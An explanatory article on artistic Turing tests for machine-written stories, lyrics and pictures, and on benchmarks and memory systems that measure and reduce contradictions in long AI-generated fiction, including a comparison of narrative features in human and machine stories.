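# Can AI write stories and lyrics that hold together and move people? Evidence and the design of an artistic Turing test

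## What is an artistic Turing test?

In an artistic Turing test, judges compare stories, sonnets, songs, pictures or dance sets without knowing which were made by a machine and which by a person. The idea adapts a thought experiment that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950, and experimenters were trying it on pictures in the 1960s. With stories and lyrics, the aim is to find out whether a machine can write something that holds together over its whole length, means something and moves the reader or listener. But judges can answer several different questions about the same pair of works, and the people who have proposed such tests disagree about which question counts.

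The machines at issue today are generative models, AI systems that produce new text, audio or images after training on existing works. *A medium that thinks*, an essay on the website of the media theorist Lev Manovich, explains that these models extract patterns from large collections of works and then generate new ones through prediction. A language model, the kind that writes stories, calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is given the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A story of 4,000 words takes several thousand such steps. The procedure doesn't require a plan for the ending, although a model can write an outline first and then follow it.

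People get stories from a model in two main ways, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means giving the model written instructions and examples, without changing the model. Fine-tuning means training it further on chosen texts, such as one author's books, which changes the model so that everything it writes is closer to that author's style. The same model can do badly in a test after a one-line prompt and much better after fine-tuning, so a result means little unless readers know how the work was produced.

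### From conversation to art

Turing called his thought experiment the imitation game. In its original form, as Rockmore explains in *Could artifical intelligence create culture?*, an interrogator sits in one room, a man and a woman sit in another, and the interrogator has to work out from their written answers which is which. Turing then replaced one of the two with a computer. The computer does well if the interrogator cannot tell it from the person.

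Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, an ordinary judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes (Gajewska, 2025, *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*). Later writers changed the threshold to 50%, the score expected from guessing. Gajewska also distinguishes two layouts that people often confuse. In the paired layout, the judge compares a machine with a person and knows that exactly one of them is a machine. In the single layout, the judge meets one party and decides whether it is a machine or a person. The choice matters for art because a suspicious judge who calls everything machine-made will catch every machine in the single layout but misjudge every human. In the paired layout, general suspicion doesn't help the judge tell which one is the machine.

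An artistic Turing test removes the conversation from the original game, so a judge who reads a sonnet cannot ask follow-up questions. Gajewska points out that prompting restores some of the exchange, because a judge can now give the same instructions to a model and an artist and compare the results.

### Detection, preference and effect

Discussions of these tests confuse three measurements. Detection is how accurately a judge identifies which works a machine made. Preference is which work a judge finds better, whatever its source. Effect is how an audience responds to a work, including whether readers become absorbed, laugh, feel grief or remember the story a month later.

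An invented case shows how results for detection, preference and effect can differ. A hundred people read two short stories about a widow who sells her late husband's piano, one by a person and one by a model. When they try to pick the model's story, 51 succeed, which is no better than guessing, so the model passes on detection. But 70 think the person's story is better, so the model fails on preference. The model's story is then replaced with another machine-made one, full of stock phrases that readers associate with chatbots. Of the hundred readers, 85 spot it, but 60 still prefer it to the person's story, perhaps because it is easier to follow. Effect can differ from preference too, since a reader may cry at a clumsy story but still judge a more elegant one better.

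One of the earliest experiments found this combination. Michael Noll, a pioneer of computer art, had a computer produce a semi-random picture similar in composition to Piet Mondrian's *Composition with Lines* (1917), and in 1966 he reported how 100 people judged the two. *Artificial Aesthetics* (Manovich and Arielli, 2022) recounts that only 28% correctly identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it. Guessing would have produced about 50% correct identifications, so most of Noll's subjects seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what a computer's picture would look like. The preference result is weaker than it sounds, since a split of 59 to 41 or wider would occur by chance about one time in eleven if people had no preference. The subjects also saw a black-and-white drawing of Mondrian's painting, without the original's surface or colour.

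Gajewska measured detection and aesthetic value separately, using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The judges were 46 Polish master's students in cognitive science or computer science. They rated how much they liked four pictures, picked the machine's picture out of five pairs and judged three more pictures singly. In some conditions they detected the machine's pictures no better than chance, and they liked the machine-made pictures about as well as the human ones. However, the machine-made pictures in the detection tasks were ones OpenAI had selected to show off its system, so a random sample of the system's output might have fared worse.

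### Boden's criterion and the Lovelace tests

The best-known standard for art comes from Margaret Boden, a leading researcher on computational creativity. In a 2010 article that Gajewska quotes, Boden counted an artistic program as passing if its work was "indistinguishable from one produced by a human being", "and/or" if people saw as much aesthetic value in it as in a human work. Requiring both conditions is stricter than requiring either one, because a program that has to meet only one could pass by writing mediocre verse that nobody can tell from mediocre human verse, or by making something obviously mechanical that people admire. Anyone who reports that a model passed Boden's standard therefore has to say which condition it met.

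Other writers thought indistinguishability was the wrong aim altogether. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, argued that the imitation game breeds tricksters, since the programmers who try to win it mostly build shallow programs that fool people for a while. The complaint came back in 2014, when a chatbot fooled about 30% of the people it talked to in five-minute conversations. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put that down to "clever hard-coded tricks" in Undark's *Can a Computer Be Creative?*

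Bringsjord and colleagues took the name of their test from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing had answered by asking whether a machine can ever take us by surprise. The Lovelace test turns that surprise into a formal condition. An artificial agent *a*, with a human designer *h*, passes if and only if:

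- *a* outputs something, *o*, such as a story;
- *o* results from processes that *a* can repeat, and is no fluke of the hardware;
- *h*, or anyone with *h*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the critique that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the agent could also explain its output, given enough time. Even with a system that learns, the designer could work out which data led to the result. Whether a machine passes therefore depends on what counts as an explanation, not on how good its story is. If a general account of the training data and the algorithm is enough, every system fails. If the designer must trace a particular sentence through the model's internal numbers, of which GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, nearly every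 modern model passes, including the ones that write badly.

Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, drops the designer's ignorance and relies on a demanding customer. It has four conditions:

- the agent *a* must create an artifact *o* of type *t*, for instance a story, a poem or a painting;
- *o* must meet a set of constraints *C*, where each constraint is anything that a person can express in ordinary language;
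- a human evaluator *h*, who chose *t* and *C*, is satisfied that *o* is a valid example of *t* and meets *C*;
- a human referee *r*, an expert on the type of artifact, has ruled that the combination of *t* and *C* is realistic for an average person.

The constraints are meant to stop a program from passing by copying or using canned answers. Riedl gives the example of a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. No program could have such a story stored in advance. The evaluator can choose whatever constraints seem hardest for a machine, but the referee can veto requests that most people couldn't meet either.

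Riedl turns this into a score by making the requests longer. Each evaluator in a group *H* sets a series of challenges, with one constraint in the first, two in the second and so on, and stops at the first failure. An evaluator might work up to the alien story by asking at first only for a boy who falls in love with a girl, then adding the abduction, the rescue of the world and finally the cat. If *n*ᵢ is the number of the challenge at which the agent fails evaluator *i*, the agent's score is

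score = (sum of all *n*ᵢ) / |*H*|

where |*H*| is the number of evaluators. Suppose three evaluators see a program fail at the third, fifth and seventh challenge. The formula gives (3 + 5 + 7) / 3 = 5. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, which is a slip: the program passed two, four and six of them, so the true mean is 4. The surplus of one is the same for every program, and the ranking of programs survives. What the score does offer is a measure of partial success. Whitby, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, names the lack of one as a defect of the imitation game, which a program either wins or loses. The price, as Riedl says, is that no particular score counts as passing.

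In 2014, according to Riedl, no story generator could pass, because most needed a description of the story's world in advance. Chatbots can now write a story from the request for the aliens and the cat alone. But Riedl deliberately left out aesthetic judgement, and the story only has to be as good as one an unskilled person could write, so a dull story that meets the constraints passes. Lovelace 2.0 therefore measures how well a program follows instructions. An evaluator could add an emotional effect as a constraint ("the ending must make me sad"), and the referee would then have to decide whether an average person could write such an ending.

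### Is imitation too easy a bar?

Manovich and Arielli's *Artificial Aesthetics* argues that computers passed the artistic Turing test in 1966, with Noll's picture, and now pass it billions of times a day, whenever a phone's software turns a careless snapshot into a well-exposed photograph. Manovich, who wrote the relevant chapter, thinks the original Lovelace test of 2001 is also too easy. He sees two problems with Lovelace 2.0. Its standard of "realistic for an average human" is unreliable because an average person cannot make many kinds of art without training, and nobody can put the exact constraints of a complex abstract painting into words. The second problem is less serious for stories, which are made of words.

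The examples only partly support the claim. A person still points the phone and decides what to photograph. A picture made of short black lines also has no plot to contradict and no character to keep consistent, so passing the test with one is very weak evidence that AI could pass with a story.

Manovich makes a stronger point when he asks which humans the machine should have to beat. Diplomas, prizes, gallery reputations and online likes each identify a different group of "professionals". Raters on photography sites largely agreed about the best and worst pictures but disagreed more about those in the middle. Old masterpieces are no more reliable as a standard, because the canon changes. A study of 95 art history books found that only 138 of roughly 11,600 paintings and pastels by 13 Impressionists appeared more than ten times. A model may match one group of humans and do much worse than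 another, so a test's result can depend on which comparison group its organizers choose.

In *Defining AI Arts*, Manovich (2019) first considers a test that a computer passes if art historians mistake its works for originals from some period, provided the works are not lightly altered copies. He finds this insufficient because twentieth-century artists kept widening what counts as art, while programmers mostly taught computers to make the kinds of objects that were accepted as art before the late 1950s. Instead of imitation, he proposes that AI art should mean art that people cannot make because of the limits of their bodies and brains. For example, human works nearly always keep to a single style throughout, but a computer might move between whole aesthetic systems within one work, in an order that is neither random nor a remix. Boden took a similar approach in an earlier talk, described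 in the *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test* report, where she collected cases of art that would be impossible without a computer and that galleries accepted for display beside handmade work.

Making work that no person could have made is an attractive goal but a poor test, because there would be no human work to compare it with blind. The test could only be whether audiences come to love the work, which Manovich does expect of it. In *Who is an Artist in AI Era?* (2022), Manovich adds that a computer should learn the process of creation instead of simulating the end product. He has also given a talk proposing a harder "Molnár test", named after the computer artist Vera Molnár. In the finished edition of *Artificial Aesthetics*, however, Manovich and Arielli now suspect that any harder test would stay meaningful only for a limited time.

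### The Dartmouth contests

By 2016, machines had not passed the easy test, at least in writing. The evidence comes from the "Turing Tests in the Creative Arts", a series that the mathematician Daniel Rockmore and the music professor Michael Casey ran at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire between 2015 and 2018. The first round had three contests, DigiLit for short stories, PoetiX for sonnets and AlgoRhythms for dance music.

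Entrants submitted programs instead of finished works. A literary program received a noun phrase as its seed ("dog" and "cheese grater" are Rockmore's examples) and had to write from it, ideally producing any number of different works. This kept people from submitting one lucky or hand-polished result. A music program started with a single track and built a set from a library of existing dance music. Dartmouth's *The Robot as Artist* (2016) gives limits of 4,000 words for a story, 14 lines for a sonnet and 15 minutes for a dance set. The organisers planned to remove obviously mechanical entries, mix the rest with human work and give them all to judges.

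*Dartmouth contests showcase computer-generated creativity* (2015) describes talk at the launch of testing whether people might prefer the computer's work. The rule for passing covered only detection, requiring a majority of the judges to rate a program's entries as human. Rockmore had also spoken of entries "statistically indistinguishable" from human work, which is a different and stricter standard. Dartmouth's *Competition Results!* (2016) gives the following outcome.

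| Contest | Machine works | Human works | Judges | Machine works that judges took for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiLit (stories) | 3 | 8 | A pioneer of algorithmic music, a radio correspondent and the president of a scientific institute | One story, by one judge of three |
| PoetiX (sonnets) | 4, from 2 programs | 6 | A Pulitzer Prize-winning author, a radio correspondent and a biographer | None |
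| AlgoRhythms (dance sets) | 3 finalists from 8 entries | 3 | More than 100 dancers, voting by text message | 39%, 38% and 28% of the vote |

No program passed. The numbers are small, but chance does not explain the sonnet result. A judge guessing at random would get all ten sonnets right about once in a thousand tries, and all three judges did it. The story that took second prize came from Judy Malloy's program, which arranged pre-written sentences at random into paragraphs. None of the judges took it for a human story, presumably because of the way one sentence followed another.

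Music programs came closer to passing, and one reached the required 50% in a separate online poll. But their task was easier, because the contest sets used existing tracks and the dancers were judging only selection and mixing. A vote of 39% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many dancers recognised the human DJs as human, and the pass mark did not depend on that number.

Before the contest, the computer scientist Manuela Veloso said in *Dartmouth contests showcase computer-generated creativity* that fooling a publisher with a story would mean more than fooling an average reader. The programs were never good enough for the difference to matter. Rockmore and Casey had expected dozens of entries in each category but received a handful, which they took as a sign of how hard the programming was, according to Dartmouth's *Can Robot Artists Create Human-Quality Work?* (2016). The next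 year DigiLit had no entrants. The Neukom Institute (2017), Dartmouth's centre for computational science and the sponsor of the contests, announced that only one program had passed that year, and it accompanied live musicians. These results show what specialised programs could do before large language models made fluent prose easy to produce, and they are not evidence of what today's models can do.

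### What a later panel assumed

By 2024, a panel of judges could no longer reliably identify machine writing. In *Creative Writing and AI*, Park (2026) describes a student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where she was head judge for short stories. The contest was unconnected to Dartmouth's. Students could submit human writing, machine writing or a mixture, and the three judges ranked all 41 stories blind. Sixteen were human work, four were machine-only and 21 were collaborations. Dartmouth's rules prohibited collaborations, according to the Albright article on its 2018 round.

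Park admits that in their preparatory discussions the judges almost immediately began to frame the task as man against machine, with Garry Kasparov's 1997 chess match against the computer Deep Blue as a reference point. They wondered whether machine stories would be clunky and "bot-like", but also hoped for a literary counterpart to the AlphaGo program's move that astonished the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They found neither, and most of the stories, whether by humans or machines, followed familiar lines to a clear resolution.

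The clearest case against assuming that clumsy writing is machine-made was "Being Ashore is a Trap", a story with an odd narrator and slightly unnatural English. All three judges were certain that AI had played a large part in it, but a student had written it without any AI, over 15 to 30 hours. The smoother "Echoes of Steel and Flesh" was entirely AI-generated and took under an hour. The winner, Rachel Chang's "Stargazers", shows what prompting can involve. Chang asked the model Claude 3 Sonnet what a robot would find interesting about stargazing, built a plot from the answers, drafted the story in a mixture of Chinese and English, had the model translate it and then revised the text herself.

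The contest shows that three experienced readers can all be confidently wrong, as Noll's subjects were. It does not support Park's broader conclusion that telling human from machine writing is "virtually impossible", because the judges were ranking stories and did not have to label each one, and most of the entrants were beginners who had practised creative writing for less than a year. The four machine-only stories all finished in the middle of the ranking, which Park attributes partly to the way teachers mark. Tidy organisation, standard prose and realistic dialogue earn a fair grade, and a language model can produce all of them within minutes.

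## Can models keep a long story consistent?

Stories in the Dartmouth contest were limited to 4,000 words. A novel is often twenty times as long, which makes consistency, the absence of contradictions in a story's facts, times, characters and rules, much harder to maintain. A writer can put almost anything on the first page, but by chapter 30 every new sentence has to fit all the birthdays, scars and promises in the previous 29 chapters.

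Suppose a story states one checkable fact every 100 words. At 10,000 words it contains 100 facts, which form 4,950 pairs in which one fact could contradict the other. At 100,000 words it contains 1,000 facts and 499,500 pairs, about a hundred times as many. The facts in most pairs are unrelated, so errors needn't grow at that rate. But in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) argue that the work of staying consistent grows faster than the text, because each new passage must be compatible with everything already written.

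A model also has to keep track of what each character knows, not just the facts of the story. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which describes a memory system for models that write fiction, gives the example of Leo, who leaves a key in a desk drawer. While he is away, Mara moves it into a hollow book. If the model's notes contain only the key's current location, Leo may walk straight to the book when he comes home, even though he has no way of knowing that Mara moved the key.

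### How ConStory-Bench counts contradictions

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark for measuring such errors. It has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a situation, such as a dog with pancreatitis who has to give up table scraps. Others give an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

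The benchmark sorts contradictions into five categories, with 19 subtypes between them:

- timeline and plot, including impossible dates and abandoned plot threads;
- characterization, including characters who forget people they have met;
- world-building and setting, including broken rules of magic and towns that move;
- factual detail, including changed names, ages and eye colours;
- narrative and style, including unexplained switches of narrator.

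In one of the stories, for example, Dorian has blue eyes at first but later has "matching emerald eyes" with his twin.

A model judge, meaning a language model that scores works in place of a person, looks for the contradictions. The judge here was OpenAI's o4-mini, and it worked in four steps:

1. It goes through the story once for each category and extracts passages that might conflict with something.
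2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction it quotes both passages, explains the conflict and names the subtype.
4. It puts the results into a standard report that gives the position of each quotation.

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the benchmark divides by length. The result is the consistency error density, the number of contradictions per 10,000 words:

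density = number of contradictions / (number of words / 10,000)

A 9,000-word story with 3 contradictions has a density of 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3 contradictions per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories, and lower is better.

The table gives results for some of the models that Li, Guo and colleagues tested, all of them from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Consistency error density |
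|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o show why the division matters. Both averaged 0.09 errors per story, or about one error in every eleven stories, but GPT-5 wrote seven times as much. Many models wrote far less than the prompts requested, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would manage a 9,000-word story. The most common errors were in factual detail and in timeline and plot.

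### Where the errors fall, and what the checker misses

According to Li, Guo and colleagues, contradictions mostly appear between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, though their own averages put several kinds of error slightly earlier. The original fact typically appears a little over a fifth of the way in, and the contradiction appears between 34% and 49% of the way through. Confusions of narrative perspective are an exception and tend to occur near the start. The gap between fact and contradiction is longest for places and dates, at about 30% of the story, or 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story.

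The errors come surprisingly early, given that a writer has more to contradict near the end. The checker may cover the end of a story less thoroughly than the beginning.

Errors also tend to occur where a model's next word is less certain. Entropy, which measures this uncertainty, is 0 bits when one next word is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. In stories by two Qwen models, passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole. A writing program could pause to check the facts when entropy jumps.

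To test the checker, the team had another model plant 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. If it does equally well on errors that arise naturally, the true error densities are about 1.6 times the reported ones. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% of the planted errors, depending on which of two conflicting figures in the paper is right. Their result is weak evidence that the software beats a careful human editor, because they earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days.

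Some of the errors that the paper prints as examples also look like false alarms. In one, a narrator who lives beneath a ruined opera house mentions a night when the house was full of anticipation. The checker flagged a contradiction, but the sentence reads like a memory from before the house was ruined. In another, the checker flagged a switch of perspective because a first-person narrator described someone else's grief, which any first-person narrator may do. The authors acknowledge that their method also cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending.

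### Writing a novel from a tracked state

Wan and Chen aimed to generate novels of up to 100,000 words with existing models and no further training. The simplest method is to ask for the whole story in one pass, but even at 10,000 words, models often miss the requested length. On their first attempt, 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stories and 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's came within 20% of the target.

A rolling summary solves the length problem. The model writes one chapter, updates a summary of the story so far, and writes the next chapter from the outline and the summary. But the model rewrites the summary every time, and details change as it does. In one of the test novels, a videotape implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates decide who may go near it. In chapter 13, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gives her birth year as "approximately 1963", and chapter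 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963.

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, replaces the summary with a structured record that they call the narrative state. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a premise and a chapter outline, with 10 chapters for a story of 10,000 words and 40 for one of 100,000. After that the outline stays frozen.
2. For each chapter, the model receives the original prompt, the outline and the current state, but no text from earlier chapters. It can search those chapters or reread one if it needs to.
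3. It writes the chapter, and the program rejects any draft more than 20% too long or too short.
4. If it notices a contradiction, it can correct a passage in the new chapter or an earlier one.
5. It updates the state once and moves on.

The state has three parts. A snapshot of each character gives their location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition, and the model replaces the whole snapshot when something changes. A list of past events covers whatever has happened that may matter later and isn't already in the outline. The third part lists promises that the story has made to its reader but not yet kept, such as a planted clue or a threatened confrontation. If *F* is the set of open promises, each chapter *t* changes it like this:

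*F*ₜ = (*F*ₜ₋₁ ∪ new promises) \ promises kept

At the end of one 110,700-word novel, the state held 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 open promises. The state was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the novel's length.

### Why a judge undercounts errors in a whole novel

Wan and Chen used ConStory-Bench's categories with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They first gave it complete stories by an earlier version of their system. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The density therefore fell from 1.78 to 0.91 contradictions per 10,000 words. It is more likely that the judge cannot list every error in so long a text than that longer stories are more consistent.

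Their solution is to count errors only in a fixed amount of text. The judge receives the whole story, with a marker before the final chapters, which total about 10,000 words however long the story is. The judge reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. If chapter 38 of a 40-chapter novel changes a birth date given in chapter 2, the error counts, but a contradiction between chapters 2 and 20 doesn't. The error density is the number of reported errors divided by the length of the text after the marker.

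The method works only if the judge can connect a sentence in the window with a fact from 90,000 words earlier. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in finished stories, with up to about 101,000 words between the conflicting statements. The judge caught all 120, but they were conspicuous, and it might miss subtler ones. It also reported a contradiction of the expected type in 6 of 24 control passages that contained none.

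The window also leaves most of the novel unexamined for every type of error except abandoned plot threads, which the judge looks for across the whole story. The formula still divides their number by the length of the window alone, which inflates the scores of long novels. In NSTAgent's stories with GPT-5.6 Luna, abandoned threads made up 15% of the errors at 10,000 words and 26% at 100,000.

### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

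The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words of checked text. Each figure is an average over about 100 stories, or 50 at the longest length.

| Model | Method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One pass | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rolling summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tracked state | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
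| GPT-5.6 Luna | One pass | 8.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rolling summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Tracked state | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the summary and the tracked state tie at 10,000 words, presumably because a summary can hold most of what matters in a story that short. At 100,000 words, the tracked state has 2.15 fewer contradictions per 10,000 words than the summary (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 3.47). With either model, the tracked state's contradiction density hardly rises after 20,000 words.

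Even at a steady density, the total number of contradictions grows as a story gets longer. If the last chapters are typical, 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words would add up to about 72 in a 100,000-word novel. The number of separate mistakes is probably smaller, because the judge counted each planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average.

The state accounts for only part of the improvement. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the state raised the density from 8.4 to 9.4. Removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.8, so access to the exact words of earlier chapters mattered at least as much.

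A tracked state can also preserve a mistake. In a 10,000-word horror story, a bishop is named Armitage in the opening chapter but Haldane in chapter 4. The model entered the new name in the state, and the later chapters used it. NSTAgent doesn't check a new entry against the earlier text unless the model searches it, and GPT-5.6 Luna almost never did.

The judge also rated writing quality, and both methods scored between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 at every length. Because no human readers took part, the experiment can't show whether people would notice the contradictions or want to read one of the 100,000-word stories.

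*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does check new text before recording it. Before writing each scene, the system lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what must not happen. For a scene in which Leo finds the key, the lists might require that the key starts in the hollow book, that Leo ends up holding it and that he doesn't know in advance where it is. The system then checks the draft, rewrites the offending sentences and adds the scene to its memory only if it passes.

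With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and stories of at least 12,000 words, ConWriter halved the error density from 0.66 to 0.33, or from about 16 errors to 8 across only 20 prompts. The 59% reduction for GPT-5.4-nano at the same length is less impressive than it sounds, because it was a drop from two errors to one. On a sample of five prompts, the checking also made DeepSeek-V4-Flash process nearly eight times as much text. GPT-5 couldn't reliably finish the longer stories with ConWriter, because repeated repairs interfered with keeping to the required length.

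### Why two papers can differ by a factor of ten

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing without any added system, scored 0.66 in the ConWriter experiments and 9.3 in Wan and Chen's, 14 times as much, although the stories are of similar length and the formula looks identical. The gap is larger between the best-known models. GPT-5 scored 0.113 on the original benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8.0 in Wan and Chen's experiments, about 70 times as much.

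Part of the gap comes from the counting rule. Wan and Chen report that ConStory-Bench's published code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur in a story, not how many contradictions. A character whose eyes change colour five times adds one error under the original rule and could add five under theirs. They report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 9.3 under their rule and 6.2 under the original. This difference explains a factor of 1.5 in the gap and leaves a factor of more than nine unexplained.

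The judges also differed. The ConWriter team used o4-mini, like the original benchmark, and o4-mini missed 45% of the errors planted to test it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all the errors in its own test, though those were more obvious. It also inflates even the stricter count by filing one error under several subtypes. But the judge can't be the whole explanation. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on stories that GPT-5 wrote with various memory systems, and the densities were 0.185 for the best system and 0.955 for Mem0, a popular one.

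The number of errors a judge reports also depends on its instructions. Wan and Chen had the same judge check 20 of their own stories with the marker before the first chapter and with no marker. The marker nearly tripled the number of reports, while the share that were correct stayed about the same. The version without a marker was a poor instruction, since it still told the judge to report only errors after the marker.

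The prompts also differed. Wan and Chen used only prompts that supply a bare situation, while ConWriter used all four kinds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.32 on ConWriter's five bare-situation prompts, twice its overall average.

Consistency error densities can therefore be compared only when they come from the same judge, instructions, counting rule and prompts. Wan and Chen's figures are good evidence that a tracked state works better than a rolling summary in long stories, but they are no evidence that GPT-5.6 Luna is less consistent than GPT-5. They also don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, because the newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

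### Are human stories more consistent?

Human novelists contradict themselves too. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, Sancho Panza's donkey disappears and comes back without explanation. But neither Li, Guo and colleagues nor Wan and Chen ran their checkers on human novels, and there seems to be no published error rate for one, so we can't tell whether 7 reported errors per 10,000 words is worse than an ordinary published novel. The judge would almost certainly report some errors in a human novel, given how often it flags errors that aren't there.

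The nearest comparison, *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025), studies plot holes in much shorter works. It defines a continuity error as a statement about the story's world that must be false if all the other true statements about that world hold. To create examples, the researchers had a model pick a fact from the first act of an old tale and rewrite the tale with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first act to the altered later acts, and human annotators confirmed that the result contained a plot hole. The main collection has 207 such stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

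Most of the models tested were poor at telling the flawed stories from the sound ones. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all did little better than guessing.

Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector to compare classic short stories with machine versions of them. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in machine summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in machine retellings with a modern setting. This suggests that the models introduced contradictions, but some of the difference may have other causes. A summary can leave out the sentence that explained an odd event, and a story that has stayed in print for a century is a high standard for any writer.

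For novels, the direct test would be to run Wan and Chen's judge, with the same window and instructions, on the last 10,000 words of a few hundred books written by people. Unedited manuscripts would make a fairer comparison with a model's first complete draft than published books would, because publishers employ copy editors to catch changed eye colours and impossible dates.

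## How do machine stories differ from human ones?

A story without contradictions can still be dull, because most of what makes a story good or bad lies elsewhere, including in its plot, its timing and how much it explains. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compares such features across thousands of stories by turning each story into answers to 304 multiple-choice questions. A program could tell most human stories from machine ones using only those answers.

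### Turning a story into 304 answers

The team began with 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a large collection of pirated books. For each story, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that could have led to it. Five models then each wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The full set, including the originals, had about 61,600 stories, averaging 4,753 words.

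The questions came from a separate set of 600 stories, six for each of 100 prompts:

1. GPT-5.1 summarised each story on a form with fields for characters, events, setting, order of telling and so on. This kept the next steps focused on the narrative instead of the wording.
2. It compared the six forms for each prompt, without being told who had written which story, and noted how they differed.
3. From these notes it proposed questions that might separate the sources, such as how often a story jumps across time, on a scale from 1 to 5.
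4. The team merged near-duplicates, which cut 408 questions to 304.

Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions for every story. The team checked 240 of its answers, on 12 stories, against those of two human readers. The average agreement (kappa) between model and reader was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Agreement between the two readers was 0.74.

Finally, the team trained a program to tell human stories from machine ones. They removed 47 questions that depended on prose style, and the program reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% with the other 257. For each group, F1 combines the share of its stories that the program labels correctly with the share of the program's labels for that group that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the two groups' scores. Accuracy would mislead because five out of six stories are machine-made. A program that always answered "machine" would be right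 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 45%.

With the style questions included, the score rose to 96.0%. Software that read the stories' text reached 99.9%, so the questions are not the most accurate way to identify machine stories. But they show that machine stories differ from human ones in more than word choice and punctuation.

To check this, Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés, overblown description and other common faults in 278 of its own stories. The program still scored 93.9%, against 95.5% on the unedited versions. If the questions measure narrative, the drop should be small, because replacing a cliché doesn't add a subplot.

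### The main contrasts

| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choice decides the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Conflict ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
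| Story names another work or author | 47% | 24% |
| Jumps across time (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |

In a typical machine story about grief, a woman feels her chest tighten, makes a decision and accepts her loss, and the narrator explains what she has learned. A human author is more likely to write that she was afraid, leave it unclear whether she did the right thing and tell part of the story out of order. The difference in time jumps is small, though, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

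The machine stories also contained more sensory description. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) found a similar pattern when it sorted the settings of English and German fiction by their role in the story. All four models tested wrote more than human authors about places that characters perceive, and less about places where they act.

None of these habits is a defect in itself. A fable needs a moral, and a thriller may work better with a single plot. Most of the human stories had no subplots either, and about half had a narrator who commented on the theme.

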